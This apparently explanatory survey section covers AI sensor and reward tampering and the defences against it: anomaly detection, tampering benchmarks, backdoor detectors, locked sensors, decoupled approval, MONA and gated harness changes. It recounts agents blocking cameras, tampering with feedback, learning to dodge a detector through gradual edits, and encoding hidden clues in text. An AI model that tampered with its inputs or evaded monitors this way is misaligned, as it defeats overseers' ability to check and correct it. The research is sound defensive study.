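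Current language models show a simple form of this gap between registering something and reporting it. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment that altered models' answers while they were writing them. In all 19 models, the alteration lowered the probability that the model assigned to the words that followed. Yet almost none of the models reported that anyone had interfered. Those that mentioned the oddity attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question, and larger models were not clearly better at noticing. The experiment shows that a model's answers can leave out information that its calculations contain, although reacting to a strange word is much less than knowing that someone has hacked a camera.

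### The normal reason

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes examining how a model's predictions arise instead of relying on its answers. It starts with clean data, in which a diamond appears on camera and people are confident that it was really there. The pattern to explain is very specific, because millions of pixels form a diamond, the views from different camera angles are consistent, and it looks like the same diamond from one moment to the next. A model that simulated physics would predict this pattern because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms.

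Suppose a burglar swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The old explanation for the picture no longer holds, because the atoms changed. The picture stays the same only because the burglar studied the diamond and built a match. Even an atom-for-atom replica would fail the test. Atoms normally stay in place because little disturbs them, but here an enormous disturbance happened to put everything back as it was. If a burglar somehow kept the diamond on camera for the normal reason, the Alignment Research Center would be willing to say the burglar hadn't stolen it.

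Yudkowsky wanted an agent to pursue the hidden cause of its readings. This test is less demanding, since it only has to recognise when the cause has changed. But it requires an explanation of the model's calculations, and nobody has adequately defined what counts as one. The Alignment Research Center is looking for a kind of explanation that is weaker than a proof and that later arguments could overturn. It concedes that finding such explanations for real models may be impossible.

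### The anomaly test step by step

A diamond can appear on camera for many good reasons, and a few cases of tampering may have slipped into the clean data. The test allows for both:

1. Explain why the model predicts a diamond on camera in the clean data, and divide the explanation into separate reasons.
2. Choose a small number, ε, that is larger than the share of cases that bad reasons could account for.
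3. Call a set of reasons "plausibly good" if it covers at least 1 − ε of the cases.
4. For a new prediction of a diamond, find the plausibly good set that explains the least of it. If that set doesn't explain the prediction, treat the prediction as abnormal.

In the simplest version, N separate reasons occur with probabilities p₁ to p_N, and a set S is plausibly good if

Σ p_k (over k in S) ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N).

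The designers need to know only how common bad reasons could be, not which reasons are bad. Suppose the diamond robot's camera shows a diamond for four reasons. In 60% of cases a diamond is on a shelf in daylight, in 37% it is on a shelf under a lamp, in 2.5% the camera sees a diamond's reflection in a glass door, and in 0.5% someone has left a printed picture in view. If bad reasons account for at most 1% of cases (ε = 1%), only two sets of reasons are plausibly good, the full set and the one without the printed picture. If the robot plans to tape a photo to its lens, no reason in the second set would explain the diamond that will appear, so the test flags the plan. A reflected diamond passes because both sets include reflections.

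The result depends on ε. At 3%, daylight and lamplight alone would be enough, so the test would flag the reflection too. At 0.1%, only the full set would qualify, so the photo would pass. The designers therefore need to set ε above the share of tampering in their clean data but below the share of the rarest good reason they want to allow. The Alignment Research Center describes an extreme case in which ε is one in a billion and there are a billion equally common good reasons, so the test would flag every one of them. It considers such false alarms manageable. The designers could collect cleaner data and lower ε, or have the AI choose plans whose reasons occur in the usual mixture.

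The reasons must also actually be part of the explanation. Otherwise, someone who could tell whether each case was good or bad could build a plausibly good set to support any verdict.

### Primes and Carmichael numbers

The test works only if the reasons leave different traces in the model. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses prime numbers to illustrate how they might fail to.

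The Fermat test is a quick check for whether a number n is prime. You pick a random whole number a below n, divide aⁿ by n, and see whether the remainder is a. Primes always pass, and almost every other number fails within a few tries. For example, 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, so 15 isn't prime. But some non-primes, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17.

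A number n with no repeated prime factor passes the test for every a exactly when p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p. A prime meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. The composite number 561 has prime factors 3, 11 and 17, and meets the condition only because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. The test's output doesn't show whether a number passed because it is prime or because of a coincidence like this.

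A program might have learned the Fermat test as its only test for primes. Someone who uses it to search for a prime with a further property that is rare among primes but common among other numbers may well end up with a Carmichael number, which can pass the test without being prime. Likewise, a model might predict diamonds on camera using a calculation that gives the same result for a real diamond and a tampered camera. A planner using this model could tamper very competently, but the model would in some sense be unable to distinguish tampering from a real diamond, so it couldn't report the tampering even if it were honest.

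Better tests for primes exist, including one that keeps halving the exponent. With n = 561 and a = 2, both 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. So 67² leaves a remainder of 1 although 67 isn't 1 or −1, which is impossible if n is prime. But mathematicians found such tests only in the 1970s, long after the Fermat test, and there is no obvious way to get from that test to the better ones automatically.

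The Alignment Research Center post reports no known case in which no efficient test can tell two clearly different mechanisms apart. Its author still sees only about a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim "different mechanisms can always be told apart" is both true and enough to rule out sensor tampering. If the claim is false, studying the model's internals won't help, because no efficient calculation would identify the tampering. Designers would then need another safeguard, such as sensors that are harder to fool than the task is to do.

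### Why a new sensor looks like tampering

A more immediate problem for sensor upgrades is that the test may be too sensitive to differences in what causes a reading. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond while the designers were collecting their clean data. Later a burglar breaks in, and the AI stops the theft with a new defence. The camera still shows the diamond, but for a reason absent from the clean data, so the test may flag the defence just as it would flag a hacked camera.

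By the same reasoning, any new kind of sensor will look abnormal. If the diamond robot swaps its camera for an infrared one, every picture it takes will come from infrared light, which explained none of the clean pictures. The test would flag both a real diamond on a dark shelf and a photo taped to the lens. Followed strictly, the rule would come close to banning upgrades, because the robot could make only repairs and would have to keep the kind of camera it had when its designers collected their data.

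The Alignment Research Center replies that an AI can do a great deal, including things no person could think of, while the diamond stays on camera for the normal reason. In some uses, it would also be enough to flag unfamiliar situations for people to review. That suits sensor upgrades fairly well, because a robot would replace its camera infrequently enough for a person to examine each replacement. But the flag wouldn't help that person decide whether the new camera was any good.

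### Where two causal histories meet

The Alignment Research Center also suggests a repair that needs at least two sensors. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of the camera. In the clean data, the camera and the plate both show an undisturbed diamond, and they agree because the diamond's safety causes both readings. If we trace the causes of each reading backwards, the diamond's safety is the first one they share.

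When a clever defence keeps the diamond safe, the diamond still affects both sensors in the usual way, so it remains the common cause of their readings. If a burglar takes the diamond and fakes both readings, the burglar is their only common cause.

The modified test looks for a set of reasons that explains as little as possible of the sensors' agreement in the new case. The set must still explain nearly all of their agreement in the clean data, and must now also explain each new reading separately.

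After a clever defence, any such set must include that the defence kept the diamond safe, to explain the readings. Because of the clean data, it must also include the diamond's safety as a cause of the sensors' agreement. Together these explain why the sensors agree, so the defence passes. After a burglary, a set can include "the burglar altered the camera" and "the burglar altered the plate" but leave out the burglar as a cause of the sensors' agreement. The set then doesn't explain the agreement, so the test flags it.

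This is only a sketch. Whether it works depends on how researchers end up defining explanations, and the Alignment Research Center has mostly set it aside until they do.

Even if it works, it seems to help with new defences but not new sensors. A defence acts on the diamond, before the point where the histories meet, while a new camera comes after that point. The infrared picture and the pressure plate may well agree because of the diamond, but the clean data contain no examples of the two agreeing, so the test may not accept their agreement as normal. The designers would have to supply those examples by running the new camera over shelves whose contents they already know.

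The designers would also have to choose the second sensor carefully. If a glass stopper weighs as much as the diamond, the plate and the infrared camera respond to both objects in the same way. The causal histories of the two sensors' readings then meet at "a clear object of this weight", which isn't what the designers care about. A hardness test or the old camera would make the histories meet at the diamond again.

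*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) makes a related distinction for faults in general. A measurement anomaly changes one reading but not the underlying quantity or its effects. A mechanistic anomaly changes the quantity itself, so the effects can spread. If the diamond vanishes from the picture but the plate still registers its weight, the fault is more likely to be in the camera. The paper's model assumes that readings have no effects of their own, which isn't true of a robot that acts on its pictures. A false picture of an empty shelf could lead the robot to put a second diamond there, which would change the plate's reading too.

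### Sensors the AI doesn't expect

A designer might hope to catch tampering by using a sensor that the AI hasn't allowed for. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes how each of several versions of this idea could fail, but doesn't estimate how likely the failures are.

The designers could install extra sensors, such as microphones or seismographs, never train the AI to predict their readings, and show those readings to the people who label the reporter's training examples. These people would catch some tampering that the cameras missed. But a human simulator can adapt by guessing which extra sensors exist, either because the AI has detected them or because it has learned its designers' habits. It then predicts all the readings and works out what a person who saw them would believe. This needn't be much harder than simulating a person who sees one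 camera.

Alternatively, the designers could train a model to predict a sensor's readings from a description of the sensor, and then ask it about sensors they never built. But all the training examples involve real sensors. If the AI knows that the room contains no X-ray machine, it may take a description of one as a sign that someone has put a strange entry in the dataset, and predict accordingly. And if the AI would have found and tampered with such a machine, even a correct prediction of its readings would misrepresent the room.

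People could also investigate afterwards, perhaps with a second AI to design the experiments. This fails if the first AI has compromised the instruments that record the results. The first AI might do this and still get the information it needs, for instance by hiding it in the fine detail of a harmless-looking video. The second AI might also propose an experiment that itself tampers with the sensors, which would make the room look suspicious even if the first AI had done nothing wrong.

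One answer is to count a room as suspicious only if a short experiment exposes a problem, but this can make a room look safer the more thoroughly the AI has tampered with it. Suppose it takes N steps to expose tampering that took 10N + 100 steps to carry out. Tampering that took 200 steps would be exposed after 10 steps, while tampering that took 1,100 steps would be exposed only after 100.

A last proposal relies on the similarity between hidden and visible tampering. An AI that can put a false picture on the screen could presumably put up an absurd one by nearly the same steps, so people could look for plans that a small change would turn into obvious tampering. The AI could defeat this check by choosing plans that fail if they are changed slightly. In the most extreme example, it first installs a device that cuts the AI's power if it departs from a fixed list of its next 50,000 actions.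 Any change to the plan then results in a shutdown instead of tampering.

These counterexamples assume an AI that is much better at hiding things than people are at finding them. A hidden pressure plate would at once expose a robot that knows only about its camera and tapes a photo in front of it.

### Testing detectors on fake measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests the vault scenario experimentally with four datasets. Each example is a text with several yes-or-no measurements of a single fact. Tampering, or something like it, can make every measurement positive when the fact is false.

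| Dataset | Text | Fact in question | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program in which a protector and a robber alter a list that holds a diamond | Is the diamond still in the list? | Greatest shine, greatest hardness, printed contents | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | A story by GPT-4 about an AI with a profit target | Did the AI meet the target? | Bank website, call to the bank, transaction records | The best technique was far from perfect |
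| Text properties | A passage and a list of conditional rules for revising it | Does the passage meet the last condition? | Whether the revised passage has positive emotions, predictions and film references | The best technique beat the baselines but fell well short of training on true labels |
| Function correctness | A program, its purpose and its test cases | Is the program correct? | Whether each test passes | No technique beat the simplest baselines |

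In one diamond example, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the functions that report the vault's shine and contents. The robber then takes the diamond, and all three measurements still come out positive.

Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then tried to turn it into a detector that separates real positives from fake ones, without using labels that showed which were which. They had a trusted set of simple examples, where the measurements were always right, and an untrusted set, where they might not be. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

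The most successful technique on three of the datasets used examples of incomplete tampering. If a vault is shiny and hard but its printed contents include no diamond, someone has probably tampered with some of the measurements but not all of them. Roger and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, to tell such inconsistent examples from trusted ones. They hoped it would also recognise tampering that had fooled every measurement. On the diamond dataset, using a small model with 350 million parameters, it scored 0.93. Another probe, trained only to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones on the theory that fakes look stranger, scored 0.91.

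Exclusion fine-tuning, which came closest to the idea of a normal reason, scored 0.89. It was meant to tie the prediction that all measurements are positive to the diamond rather than to signs of tampering. But a version that left out part of the method scored 0.90, so exclusion fine-tuning probably didn't work for the intended reason. Exclusion fine-tuning also did poorly on the generated stories.

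The best technique works only when disagreement between measurements is a sign of tampering. In the function dataset, an ordinary bug makes some tests fail and others pass without any tampering. A robot that kept both its cameras would have the same problem, because they would disagree whenever the room went dark. Roger and colleagues also point out that the technique can't distinguish an AI that tampers successfully from one that protects its sensors against someone else's tampering. The robot might set off the alarm by peeling a visitor's photo off its lens.

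Their examples were fixed, so no AI was trying to evade the detectors. They treated this as a gap for later work to fill.

### Detectors since 2023

In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) use the same benchmark to study a more general problem. If a shortcut and the truth coincide in every training example, the examples can't determine which one a model should learn. Daniels and colleagues therefore have the model learn a set of concepts instead of just one.

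Other researchers test whether they can detect unusual processing of any kind inside a model. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one group of names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another. They gave their detectors only easy questions with correct answers, then tested whether the detectors could flag the faulty rule on hard questions. Some did well on arithmetic. On the other tasks, the average scores for one of the two models were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. No detector worked for every model and task. Detection also became harder on most tasks when the researchers used more names, which suggests that with fewer names the detectors had partly been recognising the names instead of the reasoning.

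Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, come closer to the Alignment Research Center's question by asking how far trusted examples can explain a new output. They make many small random changes to the model's parameters and record how each change affects its performance on the trusted examples and on the new one. If the model handles the new example by the same mechanism as the trusted ones, its performance on both should rise and fall together. If not, the correlation will be weak.

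The new method was tested on language models with backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. One model answered normally unless a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The new method scored 0.98 on the same scale as before, while two methods that inspected the model's internal activity scored about 0.55 and 0.58. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from such methods, the new method scored 1.00.

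This is a large advance on the detectors of 2023, though it concerns planted triggers, not altered sensors. The method needs examples with trustworthy mechanisms as well as trustworthy outputs, and it takes more computation than its rivals. It may also raise false alarms about sensor upgrades. When Keenan and colleagues gave an image classifier pictures from an unfamiliar dataset, the pictures formed their own clusters, far from the normal ones. Infrared pictures would probably do the same, even if they were accurate.

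Researchers are also working on the test models themselves. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites work that recovered almost all the hidden ability of models that were deliberately underperforming. It sorts several test models by what their behaviour depends on.

### What causes the picture in each case

Cleaning the lens is an upgrade because the picture still comes from light that bounces off the diamond and through the lens, with less dust in the way. Turning the camera back after a bump passes the test for the same reason. The test could reject such a change only if the designers had collected all their trusted data through a dirty lens and defined the normal reason for the readings too narrowly.

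The taped picture is tampering because the diamond on the screen comes from a photo. It is tampering even if there is a real diamond on the shelf behind the photo, since that diamond doesn't produce the image on the screen. A designer who judged only whether the reading was correct would miss this case. As with Blackwell's comparison, the robot's motives don't affect the judgment.

The infrared swap counts as an anomaly at first, whatever is on the shelves. To approve it, the designers have to collect new clean data with the infrared camera, including images of glass. They may then find that the robot's model processes glass and diamond identically because the two look the same in the images. This would be the Carmichael problem occurring in an ordinary camera, and no test of the robot's internal reasons could solve it. The designers could still approve the camera for finding objects, but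 not for identifying them.

The alarm filter passes if the designers ask only why a diamond appears in the picture, since the camera is working when the robot installs the filter and the diamond appears because it is there. To catch the filter, they would have to ask why the picture has no stripes. Before the change, stripes were absent because the camera was healthy. Afterwards, the filter removes any stripes, so a clean picture from a failing camera has an abnormal cause. Designers who judge the change this way can catch the filter and explain what is wrong with it, but only if someone has thought to treat "no stripes" as a reading.

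## Keeping the decision outside the agent: fixed sensors and approved changes

Someone has to apply the tests described so far. If the diamond robot judges its own changes, it may install the alarm filter by mistake or tape up the photo to get the reward. A designer can instead take the decision away from the robot. One approach is to lock the sensors that feed the evaluator and let the agent alter only the rest of its perception pipeline. Another is to let the agent propose any change and have someone else accept or reject it.

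### Sensors the agent can't alter

Engineers already prevent agents from modifying many sensors, often without thinking of it as a safeguard. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) points out that simulated training environments keep the reward separate from the simulated world, and that robots often work in a different place from the machines that calculate their rewards. The paper treats this separation as a question of computer security, in which better isolation leaves fewer ways to tamper.

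*Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) applies the same idea to software. An agent repeatedly edits a coding agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and code around its language model. The editing agent can write only in one workspace. It can read, but not change, the verifier that checks results, the tracer that records each run, and the model's settings. Without these restrictions, it could raise its score by switching off the verifier or swapping the model.

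The diamond robot's designers would lock the ceiling camera and the scoring program but let the robot change its own camera and filters, which don't affect its score.

But locking a camera doesn't stop an agent from blocking its view. *MONA* demonstrates this in a small grid world called Camera Dropbox. An agent earns 1 for each block it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a block going in, so the designers expect the agent to deliver one block. Without changing the camera, an ordinary reinforcement learner pushes one block in front of it, then delivers both. If delivering one block takes 5 steps and blocking the camera to deliver both takes 20, the agent earns 0.95 for the first and 1.80 for the second.

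Locked sensors also wear out. Kumar and colleagues note that hardware failures can corrupt an agent's feedback just as manipulation can. They measure corruption by comparing the score a supervisor sent with the score the agent received, and acknowledge that they have no principled way to distinguish tampering from a failure to maintain the equipment. A locked camera therefore needs a person who can clean or repair it, much as NASA's engineers patched Ingenuity's software from Earth. The robot also needs a way to request help.

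### Acting on what an overseer would approve

In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed agents that choose each action by how highly an overseer would rate it. Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* contrasts these approval-directed agents with agents that plan to collect as much approval as possible over time. A diamond robot that plans for later approval might tape up the photo because the picture will please its supervisor. An approval-directed robot would reject that plan because its supervisor disapproves of it now.

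This resembles the rule that an agent should judge changes to itself by its present values, except that it uses a person's present judgement instead. The robot still has to learn what that person would approve of. If it learns from scores that its own actions can corrupt, the original problem comes back.

Suppose the supervisor would give 1 for fetching a diamond and 0 for taping up the photo, but a diamond on the screen adds 2 to the supervisor's score at that step. The robot receives 1 for fetching and 2 for taping up the photo, so it learns to tape up the photo. This happens even if it maximizes only the next score.

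The robot could describe each action and wait for a score before acting. The action then couldn't affect its own score, but a person would have to answer at every step. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to get a similar effect without the wait. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the supervisor's answer.

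If the robot tapes up the photo on one step in ten, the photo adds 0.2 on average to the answers to both questions. Fetching then averages 1.2 and taping averages 0.2. Fetching still scores 1 more than taping, as it would without corruption, so the robot learns to fetch.

### What the proof assumes

Let k be the action the robot asks about and δ(s, k) the supervisor's true approval of it in state s. The robot receives

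δ(s, k) + c,

where c is the corruption. It can depend on the state of the world, and so on the action the robot took, but not on k. A standard learning method, called policy gradient, changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

(δ(s, k) + c) · ∇ log π(k | s),

where π(k | s) is the probability of choosing k and the last factor is the direction that makes k more likely. Because the robot draws the two actions independently, the corruption contributes on average

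E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)] = 0.

The second average is zero because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so the robot can't make all of them more likely at once. On average, then, corruption doesn't change what the robot learns.

Uesato and colleagues prove a similar result for Q-learning, in which the agent estimates a value for each action. The agent asks about some actions more often than others, and unless the method corrects for this, the agent can end up tampering even though it asks and acts separately.

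Both proofs assume that corruption adds the same amount to every answer in a given state. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score only for questions about themselves. If the robot held up a sign in front of the camera that read "Taping photos to lenses is good practice", it might raise the supervisor's approval of taping but not of other actions. No method can learn under every kind of corruption. For example, if tampering replaced all answers with the same number, the answers would contain no information about what the supervisor wanted.

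The assumption seems especially doubtful for sensors. If the supervisor watches the room through the robot's camera, a photo of a diamond on the top shelf makes fetching another diamond for that shelf look pointless and leaving the shelf alone look sensible, rather than making every action look equally better. Decoupling works better against an agent that can corrupt the channel carrying the supervisor's answers than against one that can mislead the supervisor.

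The approval must also be accurate, so the supervisor has to know the surroundings well enough that the action they prefer at each step is the best one in the long run. Decoupling makes this harder because the supervisor often has to judge an action that the robot never takes.

### The REALab experiments

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple, behind a door that the agent can unlock, is worth 10 and ends the episode. REALab stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks in the same world as the apples. The agent can change the next reading by moving one block, or every later reading by moving the other.

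The experiments counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent read ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learner | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary learner with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
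| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Learner whose feedback it can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% rate was presumably accidental. Decoupled policy gradient matched that rate, although the approver did not try to discourage tampering.

Plain approval achieved most of the improvement. These agents looked only one step ahead, so they didn't go out of their way to reach the blocks, but they picked one up when their route to the apples passed it. Whether short-sightedness is enough therefore depends on how close the feedback equipment is to the work, and a robot that carries its own camera can always reach the lens.

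Penalizing the agent for detected tampering failed. The detector had caught all tampering by an ordinary learner it hadn't seen before. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Training a robot against an alarm for fake pictures may likewise teach it to make fakes that don't trigger the alarm.

In these experiments, a neural network trained on the true rewards provided the approval. The results therefore show how decoupling works when the approver is nearly always right, but real supervisors are wrong more often.

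### Short-sighted agents with far-sighted approvers

Under MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), any foresight has to come from the overseer. MONA doesn't decouple the action taken from the action scored. In Camera Dropbox, pushing a block towards the camera brings an immediate penalty of 0.01 and no approval, and later rewards don't count towards that step, so the agent delivers one block and stops. As training counted rewards from further in the future, the agent became more likely to block the camera.

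This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise the trick, as long as they don't see its first step as useful. The protection is weaker if one action can do all the damage, so *MONA* advises designers to make each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately.

How the overseer decides what to approve also matters. *MONA* tests this with a language model that reviews loan applications. The model first rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the rewritten text. Nationality is a useful clue in the training data, and with ordinary training the model learned to encode it in the tone of the rewritten text, for instance by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA prevented this when approval was based on how sensible the rewriting looked. The hidden clues came back when approval was based on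 having a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring its decision.

By the same reasoning, an overseer who approves a new image filter because the robot's score went up is rewarding whatever raised the score. Approval based entirely on results is ordinary reinforcement learning. But an overseer who ignores results will turn down good changes they don't understand. *MONA* gives the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning Go move that at first looked like a mistake to top players. The paper recommends more monitoring for current systems and reserves the MONA method for more capable ones whose tricks people might not detect.

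*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested using a trained model to supply the approval. In the original researchers' data, ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with perfect approval led to no hacking and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9%. With Heath's best trained approver, there was also no hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath's pilot runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent had probably learned very little. The runs don't show whether a trained approver would stay safe with a more competent agent.

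### Proposals, tests and a gate

Recent designs for language-model agents review lasting changes instead of every action. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes new rules for itself after a failure, and a program outside the agent's control decides which rules to keep. To test a rule, the program replays up to three past failures and up to two past successes. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the program keeps the rule if the target score rises by at least 0.05 in one of the failures and no score falls by 0.05 or more in any replayed case.

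The program rejected 383 rules after such replays. Of these, 211 (55%) fixed the failure that had prompted them but damaged something that had worked before. An agent that kept every rule that solved its immediate problem would have kept all 211. The alarm filter is a similar change, since it removes the noise it targets but breaks something else.

But the program would catch the alarm filter only if one of the replayed cases included a failing camera. Tayebati and colleagues say that their system can't detect damage to behaviour that the stored cases don't test. They also assume that the agent isn't trying to defeat the gate.

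*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon in which agents extend their own tools without gaining new permissions. An agent can also write a small filter, called a hook, that decides which incoming messages its language model sees. The agent can install a bad hook, but the harness records what the hook did with each message in a log that the agent can't rewrite. A person can later find out that a warning arrived and that the hook dismissed it. The diamond robot's logs didn't allow this check because they stored only the filtered pictures.

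Changes that affect other agents need approval. In Eisenach and colleagues' main example, one agent studies the logs of the agents beneath it and drafts new instructions for them. It can compare versions by running agents with different instructions and measuring the time and computation they use. The draft takes effect only after a person reads the changes and publishes it. Eisenach and colleagues report no measured gain from this process.

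They also consider letting agents improve L3M's own code, which is written in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. L3M states many of its safety properties as theorems, and a change that breaks a theorem won't compile unless it also rewrites the theorem. An agent could therefore improve its results by weakening a theorem, adding an assumption or changing the evaluator. Eisenach and colleagues conclude that someone other than the agent must hold both the specification and the criteria for success.

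This condition also explains why such designs can rely on measured results even though *MONA* warns against doing so. Results are good evidence for a change if the agent can't influence the measurement. If it can, the gate rewards tampering just as ordinary training does. A system for proposing sensor changes therefore also needs some locked sensors to measure the effect of each proposal.

### Many small changes

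A reviewer can approve every step of a change that they would have rejected as a whole, because the full loss of control may not be visible in any single step. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) gives the example of an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete work, then grants a new tool permission to write files, then turns off the approval requirement for that tool.

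*HarnessX* (2026) reports a milder, experimental case. Its gate rejected any edit that broke a task the agent had already solved. Five similar edits in a row passed, and the sixth came with a 14% drop in performance, although no edit had violated the rule. A robot that smoothed its pictures a little more each week could likewise erase the warning stripes from them.

Tayebati and colleagues guard against this by replaying the whole stored collection with all accepted rules in force. For sensors, the reviewer should also compare current pictures with those from the original camera, not just last week's. An approval can also become outdated. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) recommends continual checks because both the agent's surroundings and the evaluator can drift.

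### Can the approver keep up?

Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, revives Christiano's idea but rejects the training methods Christiano had hoped would make it work. A person going about their day considers several plans per second, or millions a year. No human overseer could rate that many for an AI, so the AI would need a learned imitation of the overseer, which might be wrong. The imitation might also lack the knowledge to rate a plan that involves ideas the overseer has never encountered.

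Byrnes looks to human pride for a model of approval-direction. Someone who admires an honest friend may refuse to trick that friend into thinking they are honest too, even if they are sure the trick would work, because they imagine the friend being appalled by the plan. The imagined friend's approval is thus part of how the person chooses plans. Byrnes takes this as evidence that approval-direction is compatible with high intelligence, but offers no method for building it into an AI.

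Christiano's *Approval directed agents* answers the worry that the overseer is too limited by imagining an overseer with powerful computers, many assistants, a long time to think and the benefit of hindsight. One approval-directed agent could also help oversee a more capable successor. This helps only if the assistants are reliable.

Speed is a smaller problem for sensor changes than for plans in general, because a robot replaces its camera far less often than it decides where to go. Designers can also require human review only for risky changes. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) proposes that automatic tests check most changes to a harness, and that people approve those that affect permissions, network access, passwords, deployment or human review itself. A list for robots would also have to include changes to what the evaluator sees, which this list doesn't mention.

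L3M gives some idea of how much time and computation automatic review takes. A second language model reviewed the agent's shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. Each review took a median of 8.6 seconds and about 2.6 extra model calls. Only 2.4% of the reviewed commands ended in a disagreement that a person would have to settle, and the agent solved about as many tasks as it did without review. A new image filter is likely to be harder to judge than a single command, because its faults may appear only under rare conditions.

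A more basic problem is that the approver may see the room only through the sensor under review. A supervisor who checks the infrared camera using only its own pictures will mistake glass for diamond. As with the causal test, the remedy is to try the new camera on objects that someone has already identified, while the old camera still works. Once the robot has removed the old camera, a mistaken approval is much harder to discover, and every later review relies on the new camera's pictures.

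### What the rules allow

A strict lock forbids the robot from cleaning any lens the evaluator uses, so a person has to do it. Under a proposal system, the approver can give standing permission for cleaning because it is clearly an improvement. Recalibration is nearly as easy to allow if the old settings are saved, since anyone can restore them.

Taping a photo in front of the camera is tampering under either rule. Software locks won't prevent it because the photo changes none of the camera's settings, so designers who want fixed sensors have to put the camera out of the robot's reach. If changes need approval, an approver would reject the plan, but the robot may treat taping up a photo as ordinary work, like moving a box, and never ask. The approval rule therefore has to cover anything the robot puts in front of a lens as well as changes to the camera.

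The robot may not replace a locked camera with an infrared one, however useful infrared would be at night, but it may replace a camera that only it uses. If the robot has to propose the swap, the decision depends on whether the approver thinks to test the infrared camera with glass. A careful approver would probably let the robot add the infrared camera but keep the old one.

If the evaluator's camera and its raw recordings are locked, the alarm filter can't hide the stripes from the evaluator, though it may still remove them from the robot's own pictures. A reviewer who must approve the filter sees sample pictures that look better than before and a short program that removes noise. The reviewer will accept the filter unless they know what the stripes mean or their test set includes pictures from a failing camera.

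## Whether reinforcement learners corrupt their own inputs in experiments

Whether designers need locks and approvals depends on what agents do when they can change their own inputs. The delusion-box argument concerns ideal agents, but a trained agent may never find a way to corrupt its inputs that increases its reward, or may get stuck using one that doesn't.

### A gripper, a bucket and a television

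In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using ratings from people who watched it through a camera. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it appeared to have grasped it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes this case among 26 anecdotes of unexpected behaviour by AI systems. In another, a game-playing agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations within the game to make it look as if it had succeeded.

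In the same year, Leike and colleagues published a set of small grid worlds for safety tests. One is a garden where tomatoes dry out at random. The agent is supposed to water them, and it earns reward for tomatoes that look watered. If it steps onto a tile with a bucket, it sees every tile as a watered tomato. A separate score, which the agent never sees, counts the tomatoes that really are watered.

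An agent can also get distracted when it has no evaluator to fool. Burda and colleagues rewarded an agent for observations it couldn't predict, then gave it a "noisy TV" and an action that changed the channel. Metoyer (2026) notes in *Satisfied, Not Solving* that the TV drastically slowed learning, although some agents still learned the task. The entropy-seeking agents that watched a random tile had the same weakness.

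In 2019, Majha and colleagues tested the delusion-box prediction on approximations of AIXI, which search ahead through possible futures. In one grid world, a tile replaced all the agent's later observations with pictures of reward dispensers. In another, the tile rewrote the observation function so that every location looked like a dispenser. Agents that planned far enough ahead went to the tile in both worlds, while those with less computing power sometimes did not. The agents knew the map from the start, except for the real dispenser's position, so the experiment tested planning more than learning.

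### Needs that an agent can reset

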